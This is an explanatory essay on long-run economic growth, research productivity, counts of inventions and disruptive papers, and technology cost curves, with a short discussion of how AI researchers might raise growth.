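Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had used accelerating growth to argue that this century could be the most important in history. In *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, he considers what would change if better data favoured separate growth modes rather than steady acceleration. He guesses that a good forecast would still show a decent chance of explosive growth this century, as Hanson's does. The theoretical case that AI could restore the feedback between population and ideas would still hold, but with less historical support.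 Sceptics still could not argue that explosive growth would break a long record of constant growth, because history would still contain large jumps. He thinks his arguments would be somewhat weaker but his conclusions would be about right.

The estimated chance of another transition depends on whether one counts in years or in doublings of output. Hanson's three growth modes span about 27 doublings, with two transitions between them, or a chance of about 7% per doubling. At recent growth rates, output will double three or four times by 2100, so the chance of another transition by then is roughly one in four. Counting in years instead gives two transitions in 2 million years, and a chance of less than one in 10,000 by 2100.

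Doublings seem a better unit than years for measuring how long each era of growth lasts, because hunting and farming lasted for similar numbers of doublings but very different numbers of years. Two cases are hardly enough to establish a rule, though. Christiano expects a similar pattern if growth is continuous, with a fair chance of acceleration in each doubling. Garfinkel, who leans towards jumps, thinks a simple look at the record should put the odds of at least one more jump above 50%, but gives no date.

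If growth accelerates steadily, a forecaster can extend the curve to estimate a date, however uncertain. Output data can't provide a date if growth comes in jumps, because output hardly changes until the new growth mode is already large. Hanson illustrates this with a mode that doubles output every 2.3 weeks and first becomes noticeable in 2041. Growth is less than 0.4% above its usual rate in 2040 and 6% above it in 2041. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it had in the previous 2 million years.

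A better place to look is among activities inside the economy that already grow much faster than the whole. In 1750, world output took around a century to double, but the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since then. Hanson tentatively suggests that networks of specialists sharing knowledge were an early stage of the industrial mode. When he wrote, computer hardware was doubling every one to two years. But he cautions that almost all such activities slow down once the size of the economy limits them, and that they very rarely speed up the whole economy.

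## Steady growth and rising research effort since the nineteenth century

The case for acceleration in the distant past depends on guesses about population size. US records from about 1870 on are far better, and they show a nearly constant growth rate.

### Two percent a year

*The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) shows that American income per person has stayed close to a line rising 2% a year for the past 150 years. At that rate, income doubles every 35 years, and it rose about twentyfold over the period. Electricity, cars, computers and the internet all arrived during that time, but none raised the growth rate for long. Jones, an economist at Stanford, suggests that a major new technology every few decades may have kept growth at 2%.

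In Roodman's fit to world output, the growth rate rises by 46% each time output doubles. If American growth had sped up in the same way, incomes would now be growing by about 10% a year.

Income in a country at the technological frontier is a better guide to how fast new technology arrives than world output is, because much of the recent growth in world output came from poorer countries adopting existing technology. The world figures look more favourable to acceleration. Cowen and Southwood (2019) point out in *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?* that world output has recently grown by 3 to 4% a year, while Europe and America often grew by only about 2% in earlier times.

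### Gordon's special century

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, thinks progress has slowed. In a 2016 book he called the century from 1870 to 1970 unique because "many of these inventions could happen only once". Running water, household appliances, antibiotics and air conditioning transformed daily life. People who already have running water gain much less from a better tap. He expects inequality, weaker education, an ageing population and debt to hold incomes back further.

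His main evidence is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that labour and capital don't explain. Gordon's figures in the table come from Mokyr's *The Past and the Future of Innovation* (2017), and the others come from Jones.

| US measure | Earlier period | TFP growth a year | Later period | TFP growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon's figures | 1994–2004 | 1.03% | 2004–2014 | 0.4% |
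| Private business | 1990–2003 | 1.1% | 2003–2022 | 0.6% |
| Manufacturing | 1990–2003 | 1.6% | 2003–2021 | 0.4% |

Gordon regards the faster growth around 2000 as a temporary burst. Growth has also slowed over the longer run. According to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), TFP grew nearly twice as fast in the 1930s as between 2000 and 2014. It grew about as fast in the 1980s as after 2000, and faster in between.

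### The price of light

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Gordon's university, replies that economists designed these statistics for an economy of wheat and steel. When a factory finds a cheaper way to make an existing product, the price falls and measured output rises at once. But a new product enters the price index only after people spend a significant amount on it, and by then much of the gain has already happened.

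Mokyr cites a 1997 article by the economist William Nordhaus, which argued that official figures had missed the true fall in the price of light. This price is hard to measure because households want light but buy lamps and electricity. Suppose a household spends $100 a year on electricity for lighting and then switches to LED bulbs. Mokyr quotes an estimate that LEDs would cut the power used for lighting by 85%, so the same light would cost $15 a year. The household spends the other $85 on something else.

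The household has as much light as before plus $85 worth of other goods, or slightly less after paying for the bulbs. A statistician who tracks only the household's total spending and the price of electricity would miss this gain, because neither has changed.

The effect on the whole economy depends on how much people spend on light. If lighting takes 1% of spending and the switch takes ten years, the statistics miss a little under 0.1 percentage points of growth a year. Earlier generations had similar unmeasured gains when they moved from candles to gas and from gas to electricity. These errors could hide an acceleration only if they were getting larger.

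Mokyr thinks they are, because services now make up 70 to 80% of the economy and their quality is hard to measure. One of his examples is health care, whose share of American output rose from 13.1% in 1995 to 17.1% in 2014. Even if medicine improved no faster than before, a larger share of the economy would be badly measured. But this effect is small. For those four extra points to explain the whole slowdown in Gordon's figures, unrecorded improvements in health care would have to be about 16% a year.

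The manufacturing figures are harder for Mokyr to explain, because economists generally regard manufacturing as the best-measured sector and its slowdown was the most severe. Cowen and Southwood add that measurement errors can also overstate growth. Unpaid household work fell from about 37% of GDP in 1965 to 23% in 2017, so some recorded growth came from people paying for things they used to do at home.

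Mokyr argues more convincingly that measured productivity growth leaves out environmental damage. If a wind farm that makes electricity for 15.5 cents per kilowatt-hour replaces a coal plant that made it for 15, measured TFP falls by about 3%, even though the plant's climate damage stops. Earlier growth was overstated because such damage was not subtracted. Some of the slowdown may therefore be an illusion, but no one has shown that the true growth rate was rising.

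### Counting researchers

Steady growth is more puzzling once one looks at how much research went into it. Bloom and colleagues, whose paper the American Economic Review published in 2020, define research productivity as

research productivity = growth rate / number of researchers

The growth rate can refer to TFP, crop yields or the number of transistors on a chip. If a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing by a fixed percentage, research productivity would be constant. Many theories of growth assume that it is.

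Bloom and colleagues count researchers by dividing research spending by the average income of men with a college degree. A laboratory that spends $10 million when such men earn $100,000 counts as 100 researchers, even if it spends some of the money on equipment. Adjusting only for inflation would make research effort appear to grow simply because wages rise as the economy grows.

| Case | Period | Research effort multiplied by | Research productivity divided by |
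|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s to 2000s | 23 | 41 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | 23 | 52 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | 23 | 19 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | 11 | 4 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | 6 | 12 |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9 | 5 |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 16 | 23 |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24 | 25 |

For the economy as a whole, research productivity fell 41-fold, halving about every 13 years. Most of the fall comes from a 23-fold rise in research effort, and the rest from slower growth in total factor productivity (TFP).

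The chip figures concern Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, or about 35% growth a year. Bloom and colleagues assumed that this rate was constant and added up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers. By 2014 the same rate of improvement took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. Their alternative estimates range from 8 to 26 times as many, depending on which spending counts as chip research.

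The crop figures count only research on better seeds. Adding research on pesticides and other crop protection makes the falls smaller, and for cotton it turns the fall into a rise.

For the two diseases, output is years of life saved and effort is the number of published clinical trials. Between 1985 and 2006, the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each cancer trial fell from more than eight to just over one, though cancer research had become more productive in the preceding decade. If we count all cancer publications instead of trials, productivity hardly declined between 1975 and 2006, so the medical results are less certain than those for chips.

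### Too few ideas, or too little growth from them?

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on the paper by Bloom and colleagues, questions why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. The choice matters greatly for chips. Transistor counts have doubled about 21 times since 1971, so each researcher now adds more than 100,000 times as many transistors per chip as in 1971 but contributes an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" For the whole economy, research productivity fell whether growth is measured in percentage or absolute terms. Because TFP only roughly tripled, the absolute gain per researcher is more than ten times smaller than in the 1930s.

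Their count of researchers may also be inaccurate. Much early invention took place in workshops that kept no research accounts, and the totals for the whole economy include spending on films, books and music. But research effort could have stayed constant only if the early figures left out more than 95% of the research done in the 1930s. Research may also draw in less talented people as it expands. Dividing research spending by wages corrects for some of this, since less productive researchers tend to earn less.

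The main recent challenge to Bloom and colleagues concerns how they measured research output. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) argue that Bloom and colleagues observed only growth, not ideas, and assumed that growth follows from ideas. They used patents to measure ideas separately from growth, matching them to census records of all American firms with employees from 1977 to 2021.

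In their data, real research spending roughly tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed flat, as Bloom and colleagues would expect. But the number of patents per research dollar rose. So did the number of breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research spending by 10% typically got about 2.6% more patents, and by the mid-2010s such a firm got 4.8% more. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken. The growth that patents could not account for declined, especially after 2002.

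Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay based on an earlier version of the study, blames markets in which productive firms no longer take customers from less productive ones. It cites a fall in the stock-market value of the average patent as evidence that firms now earn less from good inventions, but the fall could also mean that the inventions themselves are worth less.

Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, and Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented ideas could be both more important and harder to find. They also note that a firm can produce more patents each year without its stock of patents growing at a faster percentage rate. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) identifies at least five measures of research productivity that do not move together. Some researchers attribute the decline in research productivity to patents becoming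 less disruptive.

For a forecast of economic growth, the two sides agree on the most important fact, which is that much more research has not brought faster growth. They disagree about the remedy. As the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues, adding AI researchers is exactly what is needed if Bloom and colleagues are right, but may help much less if the obstacle lies elsewhere. (One of Fort's co-authors works at this think tank.)

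### Why growth needs ever more researchers

The theory that Jones and others have developed since the 1990s accounts for both steady growth and rising effort. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, sets it out with an equation that, in its simplest form, is

growth rate of A = c\*R / A^β

A is the level of technology, R is the number of researchers and c is a constant. The number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers produces steady growth. If β is 1, doubling the level of technology doubles the research needed for each further percentage gain.

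For growth to be steady, the right-hand side has to stay constant, so R must grow at the same rate as A^β. When A grows by 1%, A^β grows by about β%. Therefore

growth rate of R = β \* growth rate of A

and, dividing by β,

growth rate of A = growth rate of R / β

Steady growth requires a research workforce that keeps getting larger. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014) puts the growth of research at 4.2% a year and the growth of technology at 1.61%. The ratio of the two, β, is about 2.6, and a higher β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is 3.4 for the whole economy and only 0.2 for chips. Research productivity in chips still fell a long way because the industry increased its research so quickly.

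### When the population stops growing

Research can grow faster than the population only while a rising share of people or money goes into it. American investment in research, software and entertainment rose from about 1% of GDP in the 1930s to more than 6% recently, and it cannot rise forever. Jones makes a rough estimate of where the 2% growth since the 1950s came from:

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
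|---|---|
| More education | 0.5 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Better use of talent and resources | 0.3 |
| A larger share of effort in research | 0.7 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |

Only the last source can continue indefinitely, and only if the population keeps growing. The estimate is uncertain, because Jones assumed the strength of the link between research and growth instead of measuring it. But if it is roughly right, steady growth since 1870 does not guarantee another century at 2%, because most of the recent growth came from temporary gains. Growth in research employment has already slowed. In the United States it fell from 3.2% a year between 1981 and 2002 to 2.1% between 2002 and 2014, and in Japan from 3.3% to 0.5%.

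If the number of researchers stopped rising, technology would still improve, but more and more slowly. With β at 3 and growth starting at 1% a year, the equation gives growth of 0.5% a year after 33 years and 0.25% after a century. Technology would be about 59% better after that century, compared with 170% under steady 1% growth.

A shrinking population is worse, because if the number of researchers fell by 0.5% a year from the same starting point, technology would never reach twice its present level. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) describes this outcome as living standards that stagnate while the population gradually vanishes. He also gives reasons it could be a long way off. China and India are adding many researchers, and women were still only 12% of American inventors in 2020, up from 4% in 1976, which leaves much talent unused.

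### How growth could speed up while ideas got harder to find

Falling research productivity is compatible with the long acceleration before the twentieth century, because growth speeds up whenever the number of people looking for ideas rises faster than the difficulty of finding them.

In Kremer's model of the farming era, technology that was twice as good supported eight times as many people. If β was 1, it also made the next percentage gain twice as hard. Eight times as many people working on a problem twice as hard made progress four times as fast. In general, difficulty rises by a factor of 2^β with each doubling of technology, so growth accelerated as long as 2^β was less than 8, which means β below 3. In terms of the growth equation from the first section,

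B = 1 - β/3

This gives Kremer's simple model when β is 0 and his version with harder ideas, where B is two thirds, when β is 1.

Modern estimates of β are close to the limit. A value of 2.6 gives a B of about 0.13, or mild acceleration, and 3.4 gives a slight slowdown. Estimates from American research spending may not apply to farmers and craftsmen. If they do apply, population alone cannot explain why growth sped up so much between 1500 and 1950, and much of the increase must have come from a larger share of people working on new ideas and from their better education.

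The demographic transition ended this kind of acceleration, and growth then depended on moving a larger share of the population into research.

### What a trend line assumes

Anyone who extends a past trend in technology also makes an assumption about future research effort. If difficulty kept rising as before, extending Moore's law for another 43 years at the old pace would take an 18-fold increase in chip research. With effort fixed at its 2014 level, the 35% growth rate would halve in about 14 years. For the American economy to keep growing steadily, research effort would have to double every 13 years if research kept getting harder at its historical rate.

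A single large increase in research effort raises the growth rate only temporarily. Suppose AI doubled the effective number of researchers overnight, and their number then grew no faster than before. Technology that had been growing by 1% a year would at first grow by 2%, but with β at 3, Jones's calculations imply that half of the extra growth would be gone within 14 years. The level of technology would be permanently higher than without AI.

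Growth can stay at a higher rate only if research effort also grows at a higher rate, and it can keep accelerating only if the growth rate of research effort keeps rising. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) thinks it "distinctly possible" that automation will speed up growth, though tasks that machines cannot yet do would delay this.

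## Counts of important inventions and patents

Productivity figures measure technology only by its effect on output. Several researchers have instead counted the inventions of recent centuries, using chronologies, patents and scientific papers. Their records have thousands or millions of entries, compared with 27 in the best-known milestone list, but whether progress appears to have accelerated still depends on how they count.

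### Huebner's peak in 1873

In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), the physicist Jonathan Huebner took 7,198 events between 1453 and 2003 from a published history of science and technology. He divided the number of events in each year by world population and fitted a bell curve, adjusted for population growth, which peaks in 1873.

The table gives the values of his fitted equation, and the last column multiplies them by population to recover the number of events.

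| Year | World population (billions) | Events a year per billion people | Events a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 0.55 | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| 1700 | 0.61 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| 1800 | 0.90 | 14.4 | 13 |
| 1873 | 1.4 | 16.2 | 23 |
| 1900 | 1.6 | 15.8 | 26 |
| 1950 | 2.6 | 13.1 | 34 |
| 1980 | 4.5 | 9.2 | 41 |
| 2000 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 36 |

Between 1873 and 2000, the yearly number of important events per person fell by more than 60%, but the total number a year rose by more than half, from about one every 16 days to one every 10 days. Huebner acknowledges that the twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth, but argues that population grew faster than the number of innovations, so the average person found it harder to develop something new.

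Events per person are a rough measure of how hard it is to invent, much like research productivity. The pace of technological change depends on the total number of events, because everyone can use an idea regardless of population size. The claim that major innovations come at ever shorter intervals is also about the total. In Huebner's data, the total roughly doubled each century until about 1900, which supports acceleration up to then. It grew by only about 40% in the twentieth century, and on his curve it peaked around 1980.

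Huebner also forecast that in 2024 the rate would fall below three events a year per billion people, the highest level of the Dark Ages. *Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler, 2005), a New Scientist report, quotes him as saying that he was not predicting a return of the Dark Ages themselves. With 8 billion people, three events per billion would still mean 24 a year, about as many as in his peak year of 1873.

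Huebner claimed that the world had already reached 85% of the "economic limit of technology" and would reach 95% in 2038. He calculated the limit by adding up all the events under his curve, past and future. But any bell curve has a finite total, so the limit comes from his choice of curve. He compared the bell curve only with a model in which inventions per person keep rising. If the world kept having 40 important events a year while its population grew, the rate per person would also fall, but the total would have no limit.

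### The replies to Huebner

Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, replied that innovators are a falling share of the world's population. Much of the twentieth century's population growth was in poor countries with few laboratories, so the worldwide rate of innovations per person could fall even if each innovator was as productive as before.

Huebner had seen this problem and also divided patents issued to US residents by the US population. That rate peaked in 1916. Bailey (2005) reports in *Creative Accounting* that it had fallen by half by 1985 and recovered to 75% of its peak by 1999. John Smart, who ran a foundation for the study of accelerating change, pointed out that newer data put it at 95%. The rate has since passed its 1916 peak of just under 400 patents per million people. US residents received about 167,000 patents in 2019, or roughly 510 per million. A rate that followed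 a bell curve would have kept falling after its peak, so the series no longer supports Huebner. The recovery doesn't prove that Americans became more inventive, though, since companies may file more patents for the same amount of invention.

The trend also depends on what the counts are divided by. *The Innovation Paradox* (2023) cites a study that found that patents per inventor fell, while Fort and colleagues found that patents per research dollar rose. Huebner calculated that dividing his count of events by world income per person would have made the twentieth-century decline 2.55 times as large.

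Smart also objected that much recent progress is invisible. A Model T and a Toyota Prius are both cars, but the technology under the bonnet is very different, and a chronology may have no entry for most of the changes in between. Huebner answered that an innovation the chroniclers don't notice is probably minor. But the list he used has 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions, which show that it is a poor guide to importance. Huebner may be right that such entries made his result conservative, because removing them would steepen the decline. Kurzweil fairly called the list arbitrary, though the objection applies equally to the milestones on his own charts.

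### Breakthrough patents

Patent records are more consistent than chroniclers' records, but simply counting patents gives an improved mousetrap the same weight as the telephone. In a 2021 paper, *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, the economists Bryan Kelly, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Amit Seru and Matt Taddy used the text of about nine million US patents issued since 1840 to identify the important ones.

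They started by giving each word in a patent a weight. A word counts for more if the patent uses it often and few earlier patents used it at all. They then measured how similar each patent was to those of the previous five years and to those that came afterwards. A patent's importance is the second figure divided by the first:

importance = similarity to later patents / similarity to earlier patents

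A patent's importance is its total similarity to later patents divided by its total similarity to earlier ones. If those totals are 60 and 20, its importance is 3. A patent that resembles earlier and later patents equally has an importance of 1, whether it is routine and resembles many of them or eccentric and resembles almost none. Patents in the top 10% by importance count as breakthroughs.

Language changes over time, and the scanned text of old patents contains errors, so Kelly and his co-authors subtracted each year's average importance score before ranking the patents. The ranking therefore shows when unusually important patents were common, but not whether the typical patent got better or worse.

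Research on influential patents found three waves of breakthroughs. Electricity and transport led the first wave in the 1880s, chemicals and electricity led the second in the 1920s and 1930s, and computers and communications led the third from the 1980s on. The World Economic Forum's *What's next for the future of American innovation?* (2018), a press article on the research, reports that companies with more of the most influential patents tended to have a higher market value. IBM had about three times as many breakthroughs as its nearest competitors, AT&T and Motorola.

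Breakthroughs also tended to precede faster productivity growth, in the whole economy and in particular industries. But the link is loose, since the third wave was still under way when American productivity growth slowed in the 2000s.

The waves do not get closer together. If we date them to about 1885, 1930 and 1995, they are 45 and then 65 years apart. Those dates are rough, and the data end in 2010 because each patent has to be compared with later ones, so the third wave may have peaked later. Two gaps can't establish a trend, but they don't support the idea that major technologies arrive at ever shorter intervals.

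As with Huebner, the result depends heavily on the denominator. Kelly and his co-authors divided the number of breakthroughs by the US population, which grew about sixfold between 1880 and 2010. A recent wave as high on their chart as the first therefore contains about six times as many breakthroughs. Their count also covers only patented inventions, and the economist Petra Moser found from the exhibits at two nineteenth-century world's fairs that the patent system can influence which industries people invent in.

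### The disruption index

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk concluded in *Nature* that papers and patents had become less disruptive, using a measure based on citations instead of text. *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026) explains the idea behind this measure. A paper seems to have broken away from earlier work if later papers cite it without also citing the works in its reference list. If they cite it together with those works, it has consolidated them.

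The index takes all the papers of the next five years that cite the paper, its references or both. It then compares two groups:

score = (papers citing only it - papers citing both it and its references) / all these papers

The score ranges from 1 for the most disruptive to -1 for the most consolidating. Here are two hypothetical papers, each followed by a variation.

| Paper | Cite only the paper | Cite both | Cite only its references | Score |
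|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| A, with a longer reference list | 6 | 1 | 43 | 0.1 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 3 | -0.5 |
| B, with its references missing from the database | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Park, Leahey and Funk calculated scores for 45 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million patents from 1976 to 2010. The average score for papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field, and in the physical sciences it fell from 0.36 to zero. The average for patents fell by about 80 to 90% between 1980 and 2010.

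The average disruptiveness score of papers fell most steeply at the start. In *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), an early version of the study, it fell by 0.15 between 1945 and 1953, but by only another 0.02 over the next seven years. It would be surprising if science had changed so much more in the first eight years than in the next seven, and citation databases are also least complete for this period.

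### Missing references

Later papers that cited Paper B nearly always cited earlier work from its reference list too, which gives it a score of -0.5. If the database is missing that list, those shared citations aren't counted, and the score jumps to 1.

In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues argued that such records produced the decline, because old papers are more likely to be missing their references. They found 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with the maximum score of 1. A software bug had left these records out of two of the original charts. Park and colleagues acknowledge the bug but say that all their calculations included the records.

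The records greatly affect the averages. About 4.3% of the papers have a score of 1, which contributes 0.043 to the average. The average for all papers is 0.040, so the rest must average slightly below zero. Patents with a score of 1 contribute 0.049 to an average of 0.123. This helps explain why Holst and colleagues found that removing these records eliminates the decline for papers but only reduces it for patents.

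The original team responded in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2025). They removed all papers without references from the critics' own dataset and still found that the average paper's rank fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also ran the critics' statistical model, which includes a separate term for papers without references. In that model, the score fell by 0.082 for papers and 0.155 for patents, and both declines were highly statistically significant.

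With over 20 million papers, almost any difference is statistically significant, so the size of the difference matters more. Park and colleagues point out that a change of 0.082 is close to the gap between an average paper and one that won a Nobel Prize. But it is less than half the drop that the early version of their study found by 1960 alone. Most papers score close to zero, so a change this small can move a middling paper up to the 93rd percentile.

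Park and colleagues' strongest point is that the critics' dataset contains many works that are not research. These made up about a fifth of the works they could classify, and included editorials, obituaries, 456 "For Dummies" guides and *The Cat in the Hat Comes Back*, none of which would normally have references. Such material fell from 40% of the dataset in 1945 to 8% in 2010, so the share of works without references would have fallen even if every record had been accurate. Holst and colleagues had checked by hand 100 papers recorded as having no references and found that 93 did have them. But of the 48 that also appeared in the original study's database, 45 had their references recorded correctly there.

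The two sides also disagree about a test that shuffles the citations between papers at random while keeping each paper's number of references and citations. Holst and colleagues found that the average score falls in the shuffled data too, so the fall need not reflect anything about the research. Park and colleagues reply that shuffling barely changes how many later papers cite only a paper's references, which makes the real and shuffled averages look alike. When they left that number out of the formula, the score fell in the real data and stayed flat in the shuffled data.

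Nature published both the critique and the reply on 12 August 2026. The critics had by then softened their title to say that data problems "can partially drive" the decline. They went further in the announcement by their university, VUB in Brussels, saying that almost the entire decline disappears, but added that this does not show that science is becoming more groundbreaking. The business school INSEAD, where Park works, announced that the finding had held up when tested with the critics' own tools. Both statements are partly right, because missing references seem to account for much of the original decline in papers, but a smaller decline remains without them.

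### Longer reference lists

Even with perfect records, growth in citations would be a problem. Researchers publish more papers than they used to, and each paper cites more works. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen et al., 2024) argues that this pushes scores towards zero. In the table, paper A's score drops from 0.5 to 0.1 only because it cites more works that other people also cite, although its influence hasn't changed.

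When Petersen and colleagues controlled for such changes in 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015, they found trends no larger than noise. This is good evidence that disruptiveness did not fall much in those two decades, but it doesn't show what happened before 1995. The team also left out papers with fewer than ten references or more than 1,000 citations, possibly including some of the most disruptive ones.

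Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023), in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents*, challenged the reported decline in disruptive patents because the original study lacked many citations, including those to patents issued before 1976. As a result, a patent from 1980, for example, appears to build on less earlier work than it did. In a version published in 2024, they added the missing citations and found a smaller decline, followed by a rebound in highly disruptive patents after 2008, especially in information technology.

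### One hundred and five studies

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, February 2026) is the widest survey of the evidence. It lists 105 studies, a large majority of which report a decline. The survey is not neutral, because three of its five authors are Park, Leahey and Funk, and its summaries of the critics' papers include rebuttals.

Many of the studies are also not independent of each other. Twenty of them use the same database, Microsoft Academic Graph, and many use some version of the same index, so they can share its faults. The inventory even lists the critique by Holst and colleagues as finding a significant decline, because the critique's regression shows one.

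Studies that don't rely on citation data are more informative. One used the text of US patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others found declines in car design, across 4,114 models, and in Japanese woodblock prints. But some of these declines may happen in any field as it ages. The first car models in a dataset have no predecessors to resemble, just as the first judges in a new country have few precedents to cite. The index for American case law fell from 0.807 to 0.003 between 1800 and 2000, but this is little evidence that the courts ran out of ideas.

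Studies disagree about whether AI research is becoming less disruptive. A study of 646,100 AI papers found that disruptiveness declined from 1950 to 2014, then rose sharply until 2019, when the data ended, as deep learning became dominant. A thesis with data to 2020 found that AI papers were still becoming less disruptive in the latest years. A study of AI patents from 1976 to 2020 also found a decline in almost every branch of the field over the last two decades of that period. This may be because patents lag behind papers, or because companies patent refinements of ideas that researchers have already published. The disruptiveness index can also rise without a matching rise in importance when a field changes methods, if thousands of newcomers cite the latest landmark paper and ignore the older work behind it.

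In October, Curry (2026), in *Meta Morsels 3*, described the dispute as not fully resolved, with a possible compromise emerging.

### From average quality to intervals

Breakthroughs can become more frequent even as the average paper becomes less disruptive. If a field publishes 100 papers a year and ten are disruptive, the share is 10%. If it later publishes 1,000 papers a year and 20 are disruptive, the share has fallen to 2%, but the number of disruptive papers per year has doubled.

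Something similar happened in science. One study in the inventory followed 41 million papers and found that the share with a score above zero fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020. That is a fall by a factor of roughly 2.5, but the total number of papers grew by far more, so the number with a positive score must have increased. The number of highly disruptive papers a year stayed about the same. Park, Leahey and Funk also found this in their original study, though it attracted much less attention than the falling average.

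A constant number of highly disruptive papers a year is neither a slowdown nor an acceleration, though it is disappointing given the huge increase in research. By comparison, Korotayev's formula implies that milestones should have come seven times as often in 2020 as in 1965.

The true interval may have shortened, because the two main faults in the data both bias the count against acceleration. Missing references make too many old papers look highly disruptive, while too few recent papers do because reference lists have grown longer. Correcting either fault would increase the share of recent papers in the count, but nobody knows by how much.

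These counts also provide little evidence about the rarest events. A year's highly disruptive papers can include both a new surgical technique and the start of a technology that changes the whole economy, and the index doesn't distinguish between them. Forecasts of transformative AI depend on the second kind. The closest evidence here on that kind is the three waves of patents, which give only two intervals between waves, the second longer than the first.

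## How fast single technologies improve and spread

Records of a technology's price or performance, unlike counts of inventions, don't require judging which innovations matter. Most show fairly steady improvement, at rates that differ enormously across technologies. Computing has improved much faster than nearly everything else, and it also provides the best evidence of acceleration in a single technology.

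### Building a performance curve

To build a performance curve, researchers choose a unit that means the same thing over time, such as dollars per watt of solar capacity. They collect a price for each year, adjust it for inflation and plot it on a logarithmic scale. Improvement at a constant percentage rate gives a straight line, and superexponential improvement gives a curve that gets steeper.

Finding the right unit is often the hard part of measuring a technology's progress. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is the same as it was in 1950, but a television set is better, so the change in price per set understates how much televisions have improved.

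Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost records for 66 technologies. Thirteen showed no clear improvement, including petrol, corn and nuclear electricity. The other 53 became cheaper at very different speeds:

| Technology | Fall in cost per year | Years for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.8 |
| Hard disks | 44% | 1.2 |
| Transistors | 39% | 1.4 |
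| Solar modules | 10% | 7 |
| Cars (US) | 8% | 9 |
| Geothermal electricity | 5% | 14 |
| Milk (US) | 2% | 35 |

Farmer and Lafond used whatever records they could find, so their collection is not a representative sample of technology. About three quarters of the 53 technologies are chemicals and metals, and the data for many of these come from a book published in 1972.

### Forecasting from the past

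Farmer and Lafond then tested how well the curves predict future costs. For every technology and every possible past date, they averaged the previous five yearly changes in cost and extended that trend by up to 20 years. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with what happened.

Their model of cost is a random walk with a trend:

log cost this year = log cost last year + trend + shock

Shocks are permanent in this model. If a lucky discovery makes a product 10% cheaper, later improvements start from the lower price, so forecast errors build up over time. For a forecast τ years ahead from m years of data, the average squared error is proportional to

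τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from the accumulated shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. With five years of data, the sum is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead, 30 for ten years and 100 for twenty. The typical error grows with the square root of this sum, so it is five times as large at ten years as at one, and nine times as large at twenty. The real errors grew in this way but were larger than the formula implies, because good years tended to follow good years.

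These forecasts also test for acceleration. If technologies generally improved faster as they matured, costs would have fallen further than forecast from recent trends. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than predicted, although few of their records are long enough to test such distant forecasts.

Solar modules cost $0.82 a watt in 2013, and extending the trend gives about $0.15 in 2030. The model's 95% range for 2030 is $0.02 to about $1.20, with an estimated 5% chance that modules would be no cheaper than in 2013. By 2024 Chinese modules were selling for around $0.10, already below the central forecast for 2030 but still within the model's range.

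An older rule, Wright's law, relates cost to cumulative production instead of time. If cost falls by 20% whenever cumulative production doubles, and production doubles every two years, cost follows the same straight line over time. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, found that the two rules forecast almost equally well. According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), their errors usually go in the same direction and have a similar size. The choice between them matters if production stops growing exponentially, because only Wright's law then predicts slower improvement.

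### From hammocks to computer networks

In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) sorted 97% of US patents from 1976 to 2015 into 1,757 technologies. They estimated that performance improved by 19% a year on average, but a few very fast technologies raise the average. More than 60% of the technologies improved by less than 12.5% a year.

| Technology | Estimated improvement per year |
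|---|---|
| Managing computer networks | 229% |
| Databases and data management | 178% |
| Solid-state memory | 41% |
| Internal-combustion engines | 14% |
| Batteries and fuel cells | 13% |
| Pharmaceuticals | 7% |
| Hammocks and other camping equipment | 3.4% |
| Candles | 2.8% |

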